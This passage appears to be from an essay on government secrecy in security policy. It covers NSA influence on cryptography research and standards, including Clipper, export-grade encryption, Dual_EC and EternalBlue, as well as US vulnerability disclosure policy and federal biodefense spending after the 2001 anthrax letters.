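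In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, that researchers who presented cryptography research at international meetings might be breaking arms export rules. He wrote as a private citizen, and the NSA denied that it had prompted him. Stanford's lawyers said they would defend Hellman but were less sure they could protect his students, so he presented their papers at a conference that October. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, one of them from George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee. It withdrew both orders within months, after protests. In 1980 the NSA tried to replace the National Science Foundation as the funder of some of Adleman's research, and Adleman objected.

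Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, had raised the possibility of legal controls on cryptography research, like those on nuclear weapons, but he also wanted an agreement with the universities. The American Council on Education, which represents them, formed a Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its members included Hellman, Davida, several mathematicians, two university chancellors and the NSA's general counsel.

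In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them, and the agency would promptly return them with any changes it wanted and as much explanation as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could take the matter to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three from a list of National Academy of Sciences nominees. The committee could only give advice, so the author and the journal remained free to publish. Davida dissented, arguing that the NSA had not shown that open research did any harm, and that restraints would hold back work that banks and the public needed.

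Some researchers sent the NSA their papers for review during the 1980s, and the agency seldom asked for changes. Others never took part, and the practice faded as the field grew and spread abroad. By 1989 the agency could do little to stop publication. That year it asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students, and the company agreed. But a copy had already gone out to reviewers, and the programmer John Gilmore posted the paper on the internet.

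The voluntary review did fairly well on the test for secrecy. It was narrow, outsiders could examine a disputed request, and nobody lost the right to publish. These features probably explain why it did little harm and also why it achieved little. Similar requests for restraint followed over virus research and again in 2026, when the NSA reportedly asked AI companies to pause their work on cryptography.

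Stricter secrecy could have left users worse off. Mathematicians at GCHQ had discovered the main ideas behind the Stanford and MIT systems by 1974, but the public gained nothing from this earlier discovery because Britain kept it secret until 1997. By then the published versions were protecting credit card payments on the web.

### Clipper and the export rules

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Buying it would be voluntary. Officials wanted to offer the public strong encryption without losing the ability to tap the phones of criminals and spies. The NSA had designed the chip around a classified encryption method called Skipjack. Two government agencies would each keep half of a copy of each chip's unique key, and police with a warrant could collect both halves and listen in.

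Most cryptographers and technology companies opposed the Clipper chip. They argued that a store of everyone's keys would attract thieves, that foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone the American government could tap, and that outsiders could not check a secret encryption method. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could forge the data that told police which key to ask for, which would give them strong encryption that the government could not break. Few buyers outside government wanted the phones, and the administration had given up on the chip by 1996. When the NSA declassified Skipjack, the chip's encryption algorithm, in 1998, researchers found no practical way to break it. The secrecy had not hidden a backdoor in the algorithm, but it had made suspicion reasonable and delayed the discovery of the flaw that Blaze found elsewhere in the design.

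The export rules affected many more people. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and in the 1990s companies could easily export encryption software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit key in eight days on idle machines. The rules did not apply inside the United States, but many companies found it simpler to sell one weak version everywhere than to maintain two.

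Officials often said that critics of encryption policy would feel differently if they could see the classified evidence. Congress asked the National Research Council to study the policy, and 13 of the 16 members of its panel obtained security clearances. In 1996 the panel concluded that the public could debate the policy properly without the classified evidence, and that wider use of encryption would do the country more good than harm. The government relaxed most of its rules on exporting encryption in January 2000.

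Fifteen years later, researchers discovered that many browsers and websites still accepted the old export-grade encryption, and that an attacker could trick them into using it. Roughly a third of websites with valid security certificates were vulnerable to the first such attack, called FREAK, which the researchers demonstrated on the NSA's public website. There is little evidence that criminals used the weakness before companies fixed it, so the damage may have been small. But the episode supports Dunn Cavelty's fourth step, because a weakness that the government had intended for foreigners ended up in American computers and remained there many years after the policy ended.

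### A standard with a possible back door

Even after the Computer Security Act of 1987, NIST relied heavily on the NSA's advice because it had few cryptographers of its own. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating random numbers, which encryption systems need to make keys. The NSA had supplied one of the methods, Dual_EC. It was far slower than the others, so engineers had little reason to choose it.

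Dual_EC starts from a secret number, *s*, and two fixed points on a curve, *P* and *Q*. Multiplying a point on this kind of curve by a number gives another point, but working backwards to find the number is not feasible. The generator multiplies *Q* by *s* and releases most of the result as its random output. It then multiplies *P* by *s* and uses the result as the next value of *s*.

If whoever chose the points knew a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*, that person could collect some output, try about 65,000 possibilities for the missing part, and recover the point *sQ*. Multiplying it by *d* gives *sP*, which is the generator's next secret number. That person could then predict every later random number and the keys made from them. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft employees, pointed this out at a conference in 2007. They did not accuse anyone, because nobody outside the government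 could tell whether the NSA had kept such a number. NIST left the method in the standard.

In September 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a program that included efforts to influence commercial encryption. *The New York Times* identified Dual_EC as one result. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using it. NIST also reopened the standard for public comment, and formally removed Dual_EC in 2015. In 2014, a group of outside experts told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST then published new rules for developing standards in the open, though the law still requires it to consult the NSA.

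The NSA has never confirmed that it had a back door in Dual_EC. Michael Wertheimer, its former research director, wrote in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the method as soon as researchers raised the possibility. Reuters had reported that the agency paid RSA Security, a company that grew out of the MIT work, $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. The company denied knowingly weakening anything.

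Somebody else did make use of Dual_EC. Juniper Networks, which makes equipment for corporate and government networks, had built the method into its firewalls with its own *Q*. In December 2015 it announced finding unauthorized code in them. Researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced Juniper's *Q* with another in 2012, which would have let the intruder read traffic that customers believed was private. Of these cases, this one most closely matches Dunn Cavelty's warning that anyone who gets hold of a back door can use it.

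The suspicion also affected later work. In 2018 an international standards body rejected two encryption methods that the NSA had designed for small devices. Experts from several American allies opposed them, although nobody had found a serious flaw. NIST had avoided this problem in 2001 by choosing the main US encryption standard, AES, through a public contest, which two Belgians won. Two years later the NSA approved AES for top secret information.

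### The leaked tool behind WannaCry

The NSA's tool EternalBlue exploited a flaw in Windows that let an intruder take control of other computers on a network. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, that it had produced remarkable intelligence, and that staff had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools, and on 14 April 2017 it released EternalBlue. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, reportedly because the NSA had warned the company.

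On 12 May 2017 somebody released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locked their files and demanded payment. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts, and the National Audit Office estimated that they canceled over 19,000 appointments. The British health department later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage run from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion or more, and are rough because most victims never published their losses. In June 2017 Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. The White House estimated that NotPetya cost about $10 billion.

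The NSA's decision to keep the flaw secret was only one cause of this damage. Somebody also stole the tool, North Korea chose to use it, and the victims had not installed a fix that had been available for two months. If the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, attackers could still have studied the fix and attacked anyone slow to install it. But they would have had to build their own tool, and far fewer computers would still have had the flaw five years later. NotPetya's total damage is even harder to divide among its causes, because it also spread with stolen passwords and could enter machines that had the fix.

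These attacks came three years after Dunn Cavelty wrote, and they confirm the fourth step of her argument. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, drew much the same conclusion. He compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles and said governments should report flaws instead of storing them.

### How the US government decides what to disclose

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process ("equities" means competing interests) to decide whether to disclose or withhold *zero-days*, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how it works under a charter from 2010. An agency that finds a zero-day sends a description to a secretariat and recommends disclosing or withholding it. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies, which include the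 NSA, the CIA, Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, State, Energy and Homeland Security. They have five days to say how each choice would affect their work. If the agencies cannot agree, they vote. After a vote to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to act. If they decide to withhold the flaw, they review it every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or a foreign government are using it.

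For years this procedure existed mostly on paper. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed the flaws it knew of, and that it did so internally. The public learned of the process in April 2014, when intelligence officials denied a report that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protected much of the web. A lawsuit led to the charter's release in 2016, and the Trump administration published a new one in November 2017. Dark Reading reported that demands for openness had grown with the Shadow Brokers' leaks, and the Washington Times (2017) also linked the new charter's publication to the government's loss of its hacking tools. Under that charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), agencies are to disclose flaws unless there is "a demonstrable,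 overriding interest" in using them.

Officials used to say that they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed, but gave no totals. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, published the first counts in January 2025, in its one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including ten that it had withheld in earlier years. The other 29 were new. ODNI could not say how many of the 39 had since been fixed because the agencies don't collect that information, although the law requires the report to include it.

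The document does not say how many flaws the government kept. If the 90% rate still applied to new submissions, the agencies would have withheld about three in 2023. They also released ten that year that they had withheld earlier, so they had either withheld more in some earlier years or built up a stock over a long time. The rate also excludes flaws that never go through a review. Agencies can exempt a flaw from review if they bought it under a nondisclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a similar understanding. These exempt flaws may well be among the most valuable.

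To choose sensibly, the agencies need to know how likely someone else is to find the same flaw, and researchers disagree about that. A 2017 RAND study of about 200 zero-days found that they typically lasted almost seven years and that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of them each year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied a larger set of more ordinary flaws and put the annual figure at 15% to 20%. If those rates held steady for seven years, the chance of someone else finding a particular flaw would be about one in three at RAND's rate and more than two in three at the higher rate. The government could improve these estimates with its own records, but it has not published any.

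The process does poorly on the test for secrecy. Intelligence agencies have good reason to hide which flaws they hold, but a yearly total would not reveal any of them. The intelligence committees in Congress receive a classified report with more figures. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, a committee member and longtime critic of government surveillance, told Zero Day that this report was not enough for proper oversight. The aide said the public also could not tell how often the agencies that want to use flaws outvoted those that want to fix them.

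### Has the lasting harm been exaggerated?

The political scientist Joshua Rovner and the computer scientist Tyler Moore have challenged the idea that offensive operations undermine the internet as a whole. They studied the aftermath of Snowden's leak and of Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and then spread to more than 100,000 computers elsewhere. If Dunn Cavelty was right about the loss of trust, people and companies should have retreated from the internet and governments should have stopped cooperating.

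Rovner (2017), in *Are Cyber Weapons Too Dangerous to Use?*, reported that American offensive cyber operations had done little lasting collateral damage. A small minority of users went online less or censored themselves, but overall internet use reached record levels. Companies criticized the NSA and then spent more on defense. India, where Stuxnet had infected many machines, kept working with the United States on cybersecurity, and so did Brazil, whose leaders the NSA had allegedly spied on. China suspended its cooperation in 2014, but Rovner thought its wider quarrel with the United States might explain this. Attacks did not become more frequent or severe, and more websites adopted encryption. He concluded that officials need not avoid offensive operations for fear of "extensive and lasting collateral damage", though he admitted that the data were incomplete and that NotPetya might change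 his conclusion.

Two days later, Buchanan (2017) replied in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine* that Stuxnet was a poor case to generalize from, because its makers had taken unusual care to prevent it from damaging the wrong machines. Even spying can go wrong, as in 2012, when Syria lost its internet connection, reportedly because of an NSA mistake. Buchanan also thought that Rovner had missed much of the political reaction. China had explicitly blamed the NSA when suspending cooperation, other countries had passed laws to keep data at home, and many had set up their own cyber commands. And since governments hide most of what they do online, nobody can be confident about what caused what. The Shadow Brokers' leak, for example, might have been retaliation for an American operation that the public knows nothing about.

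Part of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. Rovner and Moore showed that people did not abandon the internet, but Dunn Cavelty's main claim was that secret flaws leave people more exposed while they use it. Rovner and Moore's figures would miss the English patients who lost their appointments but kept using email. Their finding counts against her prediction that exploiting flaws could destroy trust in networks altogether. A Cato Institute paper on cyber operations between 2000 and 2016 also counts against it, since it found that states seldom launched aggressive attacks and that attacks rarely provoked others. But the paper also found that few operations achieved much. If offensive tools bring only modest benefits, the government has less reason to accept the risks of keeping them.

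Intelligence agencies also make software safer. In the 1970s the NSA helped IBM finish the Data Encryption Standard, and insisted on keeping the reasons for some design choices secret. Many cryptographers suspected a deliberate weakness. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new way to attack encryption and found that the standard resisted it unusually well. IBM then confirmed that its designers had known about the attack since 1974. But the NSA had also favored a short key for the standard, which made it easier to break. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

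GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre reported a Windows flaw in 2019 that could have let a program spread much as WannaCry had. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a flaw that would have let attackers pass off malicious software as legitimate. The agencies disclosed both flaws even though they were valuable to spies. Buchanan adds that spying can help defenders. The NSA once broke into the networks of Chinese military hackers, studied their tools and warned the Americans protecting the hackers' targets.

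Almost all of the evidence about what the NSA gained by keeping software flaws secret is itself secret. The damage from WannaCry is publicly known, at least roughly, but nobody outside the government can say what the NSA learned from five years of using EternalBlue, or whether using it prevented something worse. Critics therefore cannot show that keeping the flaw secret was a mistake at the time, and officials would have to reveal what they learned to show that it was justified.

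### More flaws than the process can handle

AI has made the government's choice between disclosing software flaws and keeping them secret more urgent, because it has made flaws much easier to find. Companies and researchers published 48,171 flaws in 2025, and *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports a forecast of 70,135 for 2026. Most are minor, and attackers exploit only a few before a fix exists. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) counted 97 of these exploited zero-days that year, and Google counted 90 in 2025. The government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, which was a substantial contribution compared with those counts.

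*After the Flood* (September 2026), by Jason Healey, a former CISA strategist, and Daniel, argues that the coming flood of software flaws requires changes to the process for deciding whether to disclose them. A committee that gives its members five days to comment on each flaw could not keep up with thousands. AI should also change the decisions themselves. If many people can use similar models to search the same software, a secret flaw is less likely to stay secret, so keeping it becomes riskier. An agency that can easily find another flaw also loses less by giving one up. Both points favor disclosure, unless officials conclude that rivals are storing flaws and that they must do the same. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) highlights an article that describes growing tension between offensive and defensive interests as the United States and China learn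 to find flaws with AI.

Congress has written only the reporting requirement into law, so a president can change the rest of the process if the administration notifies the intelligence committees. Healey told Zero Day in 2025 that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the presumption, so that agencies would keep flaws secret unless they had a reason to disclose them.

The administration's main public response to the flood has been to organize repairs. In July 2026 it launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses AI to gather reports of flaws from government and industry, rank them and coordinate the fixes. Gold Eagle cannot order companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep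 skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said the government had promised too much, but the program could help organizations decide what to fix first.

Gold Eagle could do much of what Dunn Cavelty recommended, but its members include the Defense Department, which houses the NSA and Cyber Command. At the launch, the White House had not said which agency would run the clearinghouse or how it would protect the information it received. Spy agencies would like to know about unfixed flaws, so a company that reports one will want to know who can see the report and whether they may exploit the flaw before it is fixed.

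## What did the biodefense money after 2001 buy?

In September 2001, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington, somebody began mailing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. Biodefense, the work of preventing, detecting and treating the effects of deliberate biological attack, had been a fairly small specialty before the letters. Within a year the government was spending about $5 billion annually on it, well above CISA's 2025 budget.

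Officials had described disease as a security threat before the anthrax letters. President Bill Clinton warned of biological terrorism in the late 1990s, and in 1999 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began managing a national stockpile of medicines. But spending rose sharply only after the letters. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* puts federal biodefense spending at $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2001 and $5.0 billion in 2002. Biodefense spending by the Department of Health and Human Services rose about ninefold, from $324 million to nearly $3 billion. The letters therefore explain the size of the increase better than the security framing does. The framing probably had more influence on what the government bought, such as vaccine stockpiles against particular weapons and sensors to detect an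 attack.

### Where the money went

The government kept no official total. Departments negotiated their biodefense budgets separately with the White House budget office, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018), and Kostel, in *Biodefense*, adds that agencies often combined the money with funds for chemical and nuclear threats. The most widely used figures come from a series of yearly articles by researchers at a health security center in Baltimore. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, extended the series to 2014. They counted civilian programs and left out money for pandemic flu alone and for protecting troops. Their figures, in billions of dollars, are as follows:

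| Fiscal year | Health and Human Services | Homeland Security | Defense | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | 14.9 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 24.4 |
| 2006 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.8 |
| 2007 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 2008 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 2009 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| 2010 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| 2011 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| 2012 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
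| 2013 (estimate) | 4.0 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 5.9 |
| 2014 (request) | 4.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 6.7 |
| All years | 51.7 | 11.6 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 78.8 |

The jump in 2009 came from $2.2 billion for Project BioShield, a program to buy drugs and vaccines. The increase in the 2014 request was mostly for building an animal disease laboratory. Otherwise spending was steady.

Some accounts put U.S. biodefense spending at $41 billion and others at $60 billion. Both figures fit this series, in which the running total was $41.2 billion through 2008 and $60.7 billion through 2011. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted $48.3 billion for 2001 to 2008 because it included more military work and $1.3 billion for the Postal Service. Its next edition, *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense, Fiscal Years 2001-2009* (2008), counted nearly $50 billion plus $9 billion requested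 for 2009, which also comes to about $60 billion.

Some writers also mistake the totals for research spending. Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath* describes the $41 billion as research funds, and *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* describes about $79 billion as spending on biodefense research. In Sell and Watson's figures, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most civilian medical research, received about $10 billion through 2008 and $18.5 billion through 2014. Much of the rest paid for hospital planning, state health departments, food inspection and the stockpile.

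Only $13.9 billion of the $78.8 billion went to programs whose sole purpose was biodefense. The other $64.9 billion, or 82%, went to programs that also served public health or science more generally, such as grants to help hospitals handle a surge of patients. Most of the money therefore brought the public some benefit even though no large attack followed. But the total overstates spending on biodefense, because biodefense was a secondary goal of some of these programs.

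Much of the money was new. The biodefense budget of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that studies infections, rose from $270 million in 2002 to $1.75 billion in 2003, a shift that many microbiologists later protested. NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, promised that within ten years the institute would produce a vaccine, a drug and an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens vaccines, for each of about two dozen diseases. Many experts thought it could not meet that goal, and six years later no company was manufacturing any of these products commercially. An unnamed scientist told Scientific American that Fauci had accepted the goal from the Bush administration to keep the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security from getting the work.

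### A guaranteed buyer

Drug companies had little reason to develop treatments for inhaled anthrax or smallpox because almost nobody catches them. The government was the only likely customer, and a company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a product without knowing whether the government would buy it. President George W. Bush proposed Project BioShield in 2003 to solve this problem, and Congress passed it the next year. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* explains, the program worked in four steps:

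1. The Department of Homeland Security determined that a germ, chemical or radiation source posed a "material threat" to the population.
2. The health department signed a contract for a *medical countermeasure*, meaning a vaccine, drug or test for use against such a threat. The product could still be eight years from approval, a limit that Congress later extended to ten.
3. The contract fixed the quantity and the price.
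4. The company finished developing the product, and the government paid when it reached the stockpile.

Congress set aside $5.6 billion in advance for the first ten years so that companies would not have to worry about each year's budget. The guarantee removed the risk that nobody would buy a successful product, but not the risk that the product would fail, which is high for vaccines.

In November 2004 the health department awarded the first contract, promising VaxGen, a small California company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, enough for 25 million people. The older vaccine needed six doses over 18 months, and the new one was supposed to need three. VaxGen had to deliver the first 25 million doses within two years, although it had not finished the second of the three usual stages of human trials. GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) reports that one official put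 the chance of success at 80% to 90%, while VaxGen put it at 10% to 15%. Industry experts told GAO that vaccines at this stage had about a 30% chance of success and were usually five to eight years from completion.

VaxGen never had more than about 120 employees, and several important ones left. Its vaccine lost potency in storage, and in November 2006 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped the next trial. The health department canceled the contract on 19 December. VaxGen kept only about $2 million for security improvements, so the main loss was time. The FDA did not approve a newer anthrax vaccine, from another company, until July 2023.

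President Bush signed a law to repair the program on the day of the cancellation, according to CIDRAP News' *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006). The law created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) inside the health department. NIH paid for early research and BioShield paid for finished products, but companies had struggled to pay for the large trials and factories needed in between. BARDA could fund that work. The law also let the government pay up to half the value of a BioShield contract as the company reached agreed milestones. These changes addressed the main flaw the VaxGen contract had exposed and were meant to attract the large drug companies, which had mostly ignored BioShield.

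By the end of 2011, BioShield had committed about $2.6 billion to the following products, according to figures from Sell and Watson and the Congressional Research Service:

| Threat | Product | Quantity | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | The older vaccine | 28.75 million doses | $691 million |
| Anthrax | Two antibody treatments | 75,000 courses | $470 million |
| Smallpox | A safer vaccine for people with certain medical conditions | 20 million doses | $505 million |
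| Smallpox | An antiviral drug, later named tecovirimat | 1.7 million courses | $433 million |
| Botulism | An antitoxin | 200,000 doses | $476 million |
| Radiation | Two drugs | 5.3 million doses | $40 million |

BioCentury's *Biodefense report card*, published ten years after the anthrax letters, judged progress "frustratingly slow". The stockpile held enough smallpox vaccine for every American, most of it bought outside BioShield, and enough anthrax vaccine for about 9.6 million civilians. The stockpile had no new products for most of the dozen germs on the government's list, although ordinary antibiotics can treat some of them, such as plague. BARDA's director, Robin Robinson, replied that the effort had started from nothing and that within four or five years it would have bought or be developing products for the full range of likely threats. By 2014, BioShield's purchases against germs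 and their toxins still covered only anthrax, smallpox and botulism.

BioShield also spent much less than Congress planned. Congress took back or transferred $2.3 billion of the original $5.6 billion. About $1.8 billion of that went to BARDA for earlier-stage development, so most of the diverted money stayed in biodefense. The transfers suggest that the original plan put too much money into buying products and too little into developing them.

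### Smallpox shots and air sensors

Buying a vaccine is easier than persuading people to take it. In December 2002, as the administration prepared for war with Iraq, President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate health workers against smallpox, a disease eradicated by 1980. The government had no evidence of an imminent attack. It aimed to vaccinate about 500,000 people in 30 days and then up to 10 million more health workers, police officers and firefighters.

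Civilian smallpox vaccination began on 24 January 2003. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) reports that about 1,000 people received the vaccine in the first two weeks, and then 3,000 to 5,000 a week. In late March, three people who had received it died of heart attacks. Researchers later found no sign that the vaccine had caused these deaths, but it did appear to cause some cases of heart inflammation. The number vaccinated each week fell to a few hundred by the end of April. By 25 July the program had vaccinated 38,004 people, or 7.6% of its first target, and in August 2004 it vaccinated five. PBS (2003) reported that the armed forces, which could order people to take the vaccine, had vaccinated more than 450,000 by August 2003.

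At first, most of the civilian hospital staff who responded to surveys said they would take the vaccine (61% and 73% in two surveys in late 2002). The Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program* found that officials never fully explained why smallpox was the main danger, why vaccination was urgent or why they had chosen such high targets. The CDC's outside advisers had originally recommended vaccinating no more than 20,000 people. The Institute thought the administration had probably restricted what the CDC could say. One hospital executive told its committee that he feared the government was hiding evidence of a worse threat. Congress did not agree on compensation for people harmed by the vaccine until April 2003, when the program was already failing.

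In the Copenhagen School's terms, the politicians who approved the program accepted the security claim, but the nurses and doctors whose consent it needed did not. Some of the secrecy may have been necessary to protect intelligence, but health workers needed more information to weigh a known medical risk against an unknown threat. The program also did poorly on the test for resources. In a March 2003 survey of local health agencies, 79% said their work on smallpox had harmed their other preparations for bioterrorism.

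In 2003 the government began installing BioWatch, a network of air sensors in more than 30 cities, to detect an attack before people fell ill. Technicians collect the filters and take them to a laboratory, so a warning can come 12 to 36 hours after a release. That could still help, because anthrax treatment is more successful if it starts before symptoms appear. But between 2003 and 2014 the system reported dangerous germs 149 times, and none of the reports came from an attack. Many sensors had probably picked up harmless relatives of the target germs, or germs that occur naturally in the soil.

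BioWatch cost about $750 million from 2007 to 2014, according to Sell and Watson's figures. Homeland Security tried to develop a version that would analyze the air automatically within a few hours, but requested no money for it in 2014 and canceled it that April. GAO found in 2015 that the department still lacked reliable information about what the existing sensors could detect. After twelve years, the government could not show whether BioWatch would detect an attack.

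### Uses in later epidemics

Defenders of biodefense spending often argue that it also helps against natural epidemics. The evidence is best for products that the government funded as defenses against an attack and that doctors later used in an epidemic. The safer smallpox vaccine, now called Jynneos, is the clearest example. NIH and BARDA supported its development, and BioShield began buying it in 2007. The FDA approved it in 2019 for smallpox and mpox, a related but usually milder disease.

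When mpox spread around the world in 2022, the United States gave more than a million doses of the Jynneos vaccine. American studies estimated that two doses prevented about two thirds to nine tenths of cases. The outbreak slowed both because of the vaccine and because people at risk changed their behavior. No other vaccine with a similar safety record was ready, and without the fear of a smallpox attack, the United States would have had little reason to pay for one.

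The same case shows how a stockpile can fail. The government had bought more than 20 million doses but let them expire while it waited for a longer-lasting freeze-dried version. In May 2022 it had only about 2,400 usable doses in the country. More doses and bulk vaccine were in Denmark, and officials took months to get enough of the bulk vaccine into vials. They eventually stretched the supply by injecting one fifth of the normal dose into the skin instead of beneath it.

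By 2011, BioShield had spent $433 million on the antiviral tecovirimat. Thousands of American patients took it for mpox in 2022. In two large trials reported in 2024, it did not heal patients' sores faster than a placebo. It might still work against smallpox, but researchers cannot test that in people because the disease no longer exists in nature.

The BioShield law's most useful provision may have been one largely unrelated to purchasing, which let the health secretary authorize an unapproved product in an emergency if its likely benefits outweighed its risks and no adequate approved alternative existed. The FDA used this power for COVID-19 tests and treatments, and for the first vaccines in December 2020. Congress could have passed a similar law in 2020, but officials would not have had the experience they gained from using the procedure in earlier outbreaks.

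The record on Ebola is more mixed. The government had listed the virus as a material threat by 2007, but no vaccine had been approved when an epidemic that killed more than 11,000 people began in West Africa in 2014. Canadian government scientists had created a promising vaccine years earlier, partly with biodefense money, and the Pentagon had supported some of the animal research. The large human trials began only after the epidemic had become an international emergency. More than 300,000 people later received this vaccine during an epidemic in Congo between 2018 and 2020. BARDA began funding an antibody treatment from Regeneron in September 2015, late in the West African epidemic. In a trial in Congo, about 34% of patients who received it died, compared with 50% of those who received an older antibody treatment. Biodefense programs helped produce both the vaccine and the treatment, but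 much of the money and urgency came in response to the epidemic.

The COVID-19 vaccines have a looser connection to biodefense, and Moderna's might well have existed without the biodefense budget. In 2013 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, awarded Moderna up to $25 million to develop medicines from messenger RNA, the technology behind its vaccine. Private investors put in far more. Scientists at NIAID's Vaccine Research Center helped design the vaccine's key protein, drawing on years of work on other viruses, but the government had founded the center to develop an HIV vaccine.

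BARDA contributed more directly in 2020, because it already had staff who knew how to write contracts for unfinished vaccines. It funded much of the government-supported development. The $1.95 billion order for Pfizer's vaccine worked much like an early BioShield contract, since the government promised to buy 100 million doses but would pay only if the vaccine succeeded. Pfizer, unlike VaxGen, could afford that risk.

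The manufacturing contracts performed much worse. In 2012 the health department hired Emergent BioSolutions, which makes the older anthrax vaccine, to keep a Baltimore factory ready for emergencies. In early 2021, workers there contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine with ingredients from AstraZeneca's, ruining up to 15 million doses. Congressional investigators later found that quality problems at Emergent had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses. The government had paid for spare capacity for years without making sure the factory could use it safely.

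Other benefits are harder to measure. The CDC's Laboratory Response Network, which connects public laboratories that can identify dangerous germs, had a working test for mpox and related viruses when the 2022 outbreak began. BARDA spent $959 million on new antibiotics between 2010 and 2019, according to *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research*, and helped found CARB-X, an international partnership against drug-resistant bacteria. Drug companies have neglected antibiotics because new ones rarely earn much, so this money may have had a larger effect than it would have elsewhere.

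### Did the money last?

Deudney had warned that security language would produce a burst of attention followed by indifference. At a U.S. House hearing in the 113th Congress (2013–2014), a member feared that "people have lost sight" of what a biological attack could do. But the budget fell much less than attention did. Excluding BioShield's irregular payments, civilian biodefense spending stayed between about $5.5 billion and $6.4 billion a year from 2006 to 2014, although inflation reduced its value.

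Total funding held steady, but local preparedness was cut. The 2014 budget request put the CDC's grants to state and local health departments 30% below their 2002 level and hospital preparedness grants 46% below their 2006 level. Watson, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017) argued in *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* that Ebola and Zika had shown why the country needed to keep investing in such work. Companies lobby for new stockpile orders, but few people may notice when a county health department loses a nurse until the next epidemic.

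By then, many programs had moved from bioterrorism alone to *health security*, which also covers epidemics and accidents. Watson and Watson (2017) estimated in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* that this wider category would receive $12.9 billion in 2017, with about 13% going to programs against bioterrorism. The change helped biodefense programs justify their budgets in years without an attack and moved them closer to a risk-based framing.

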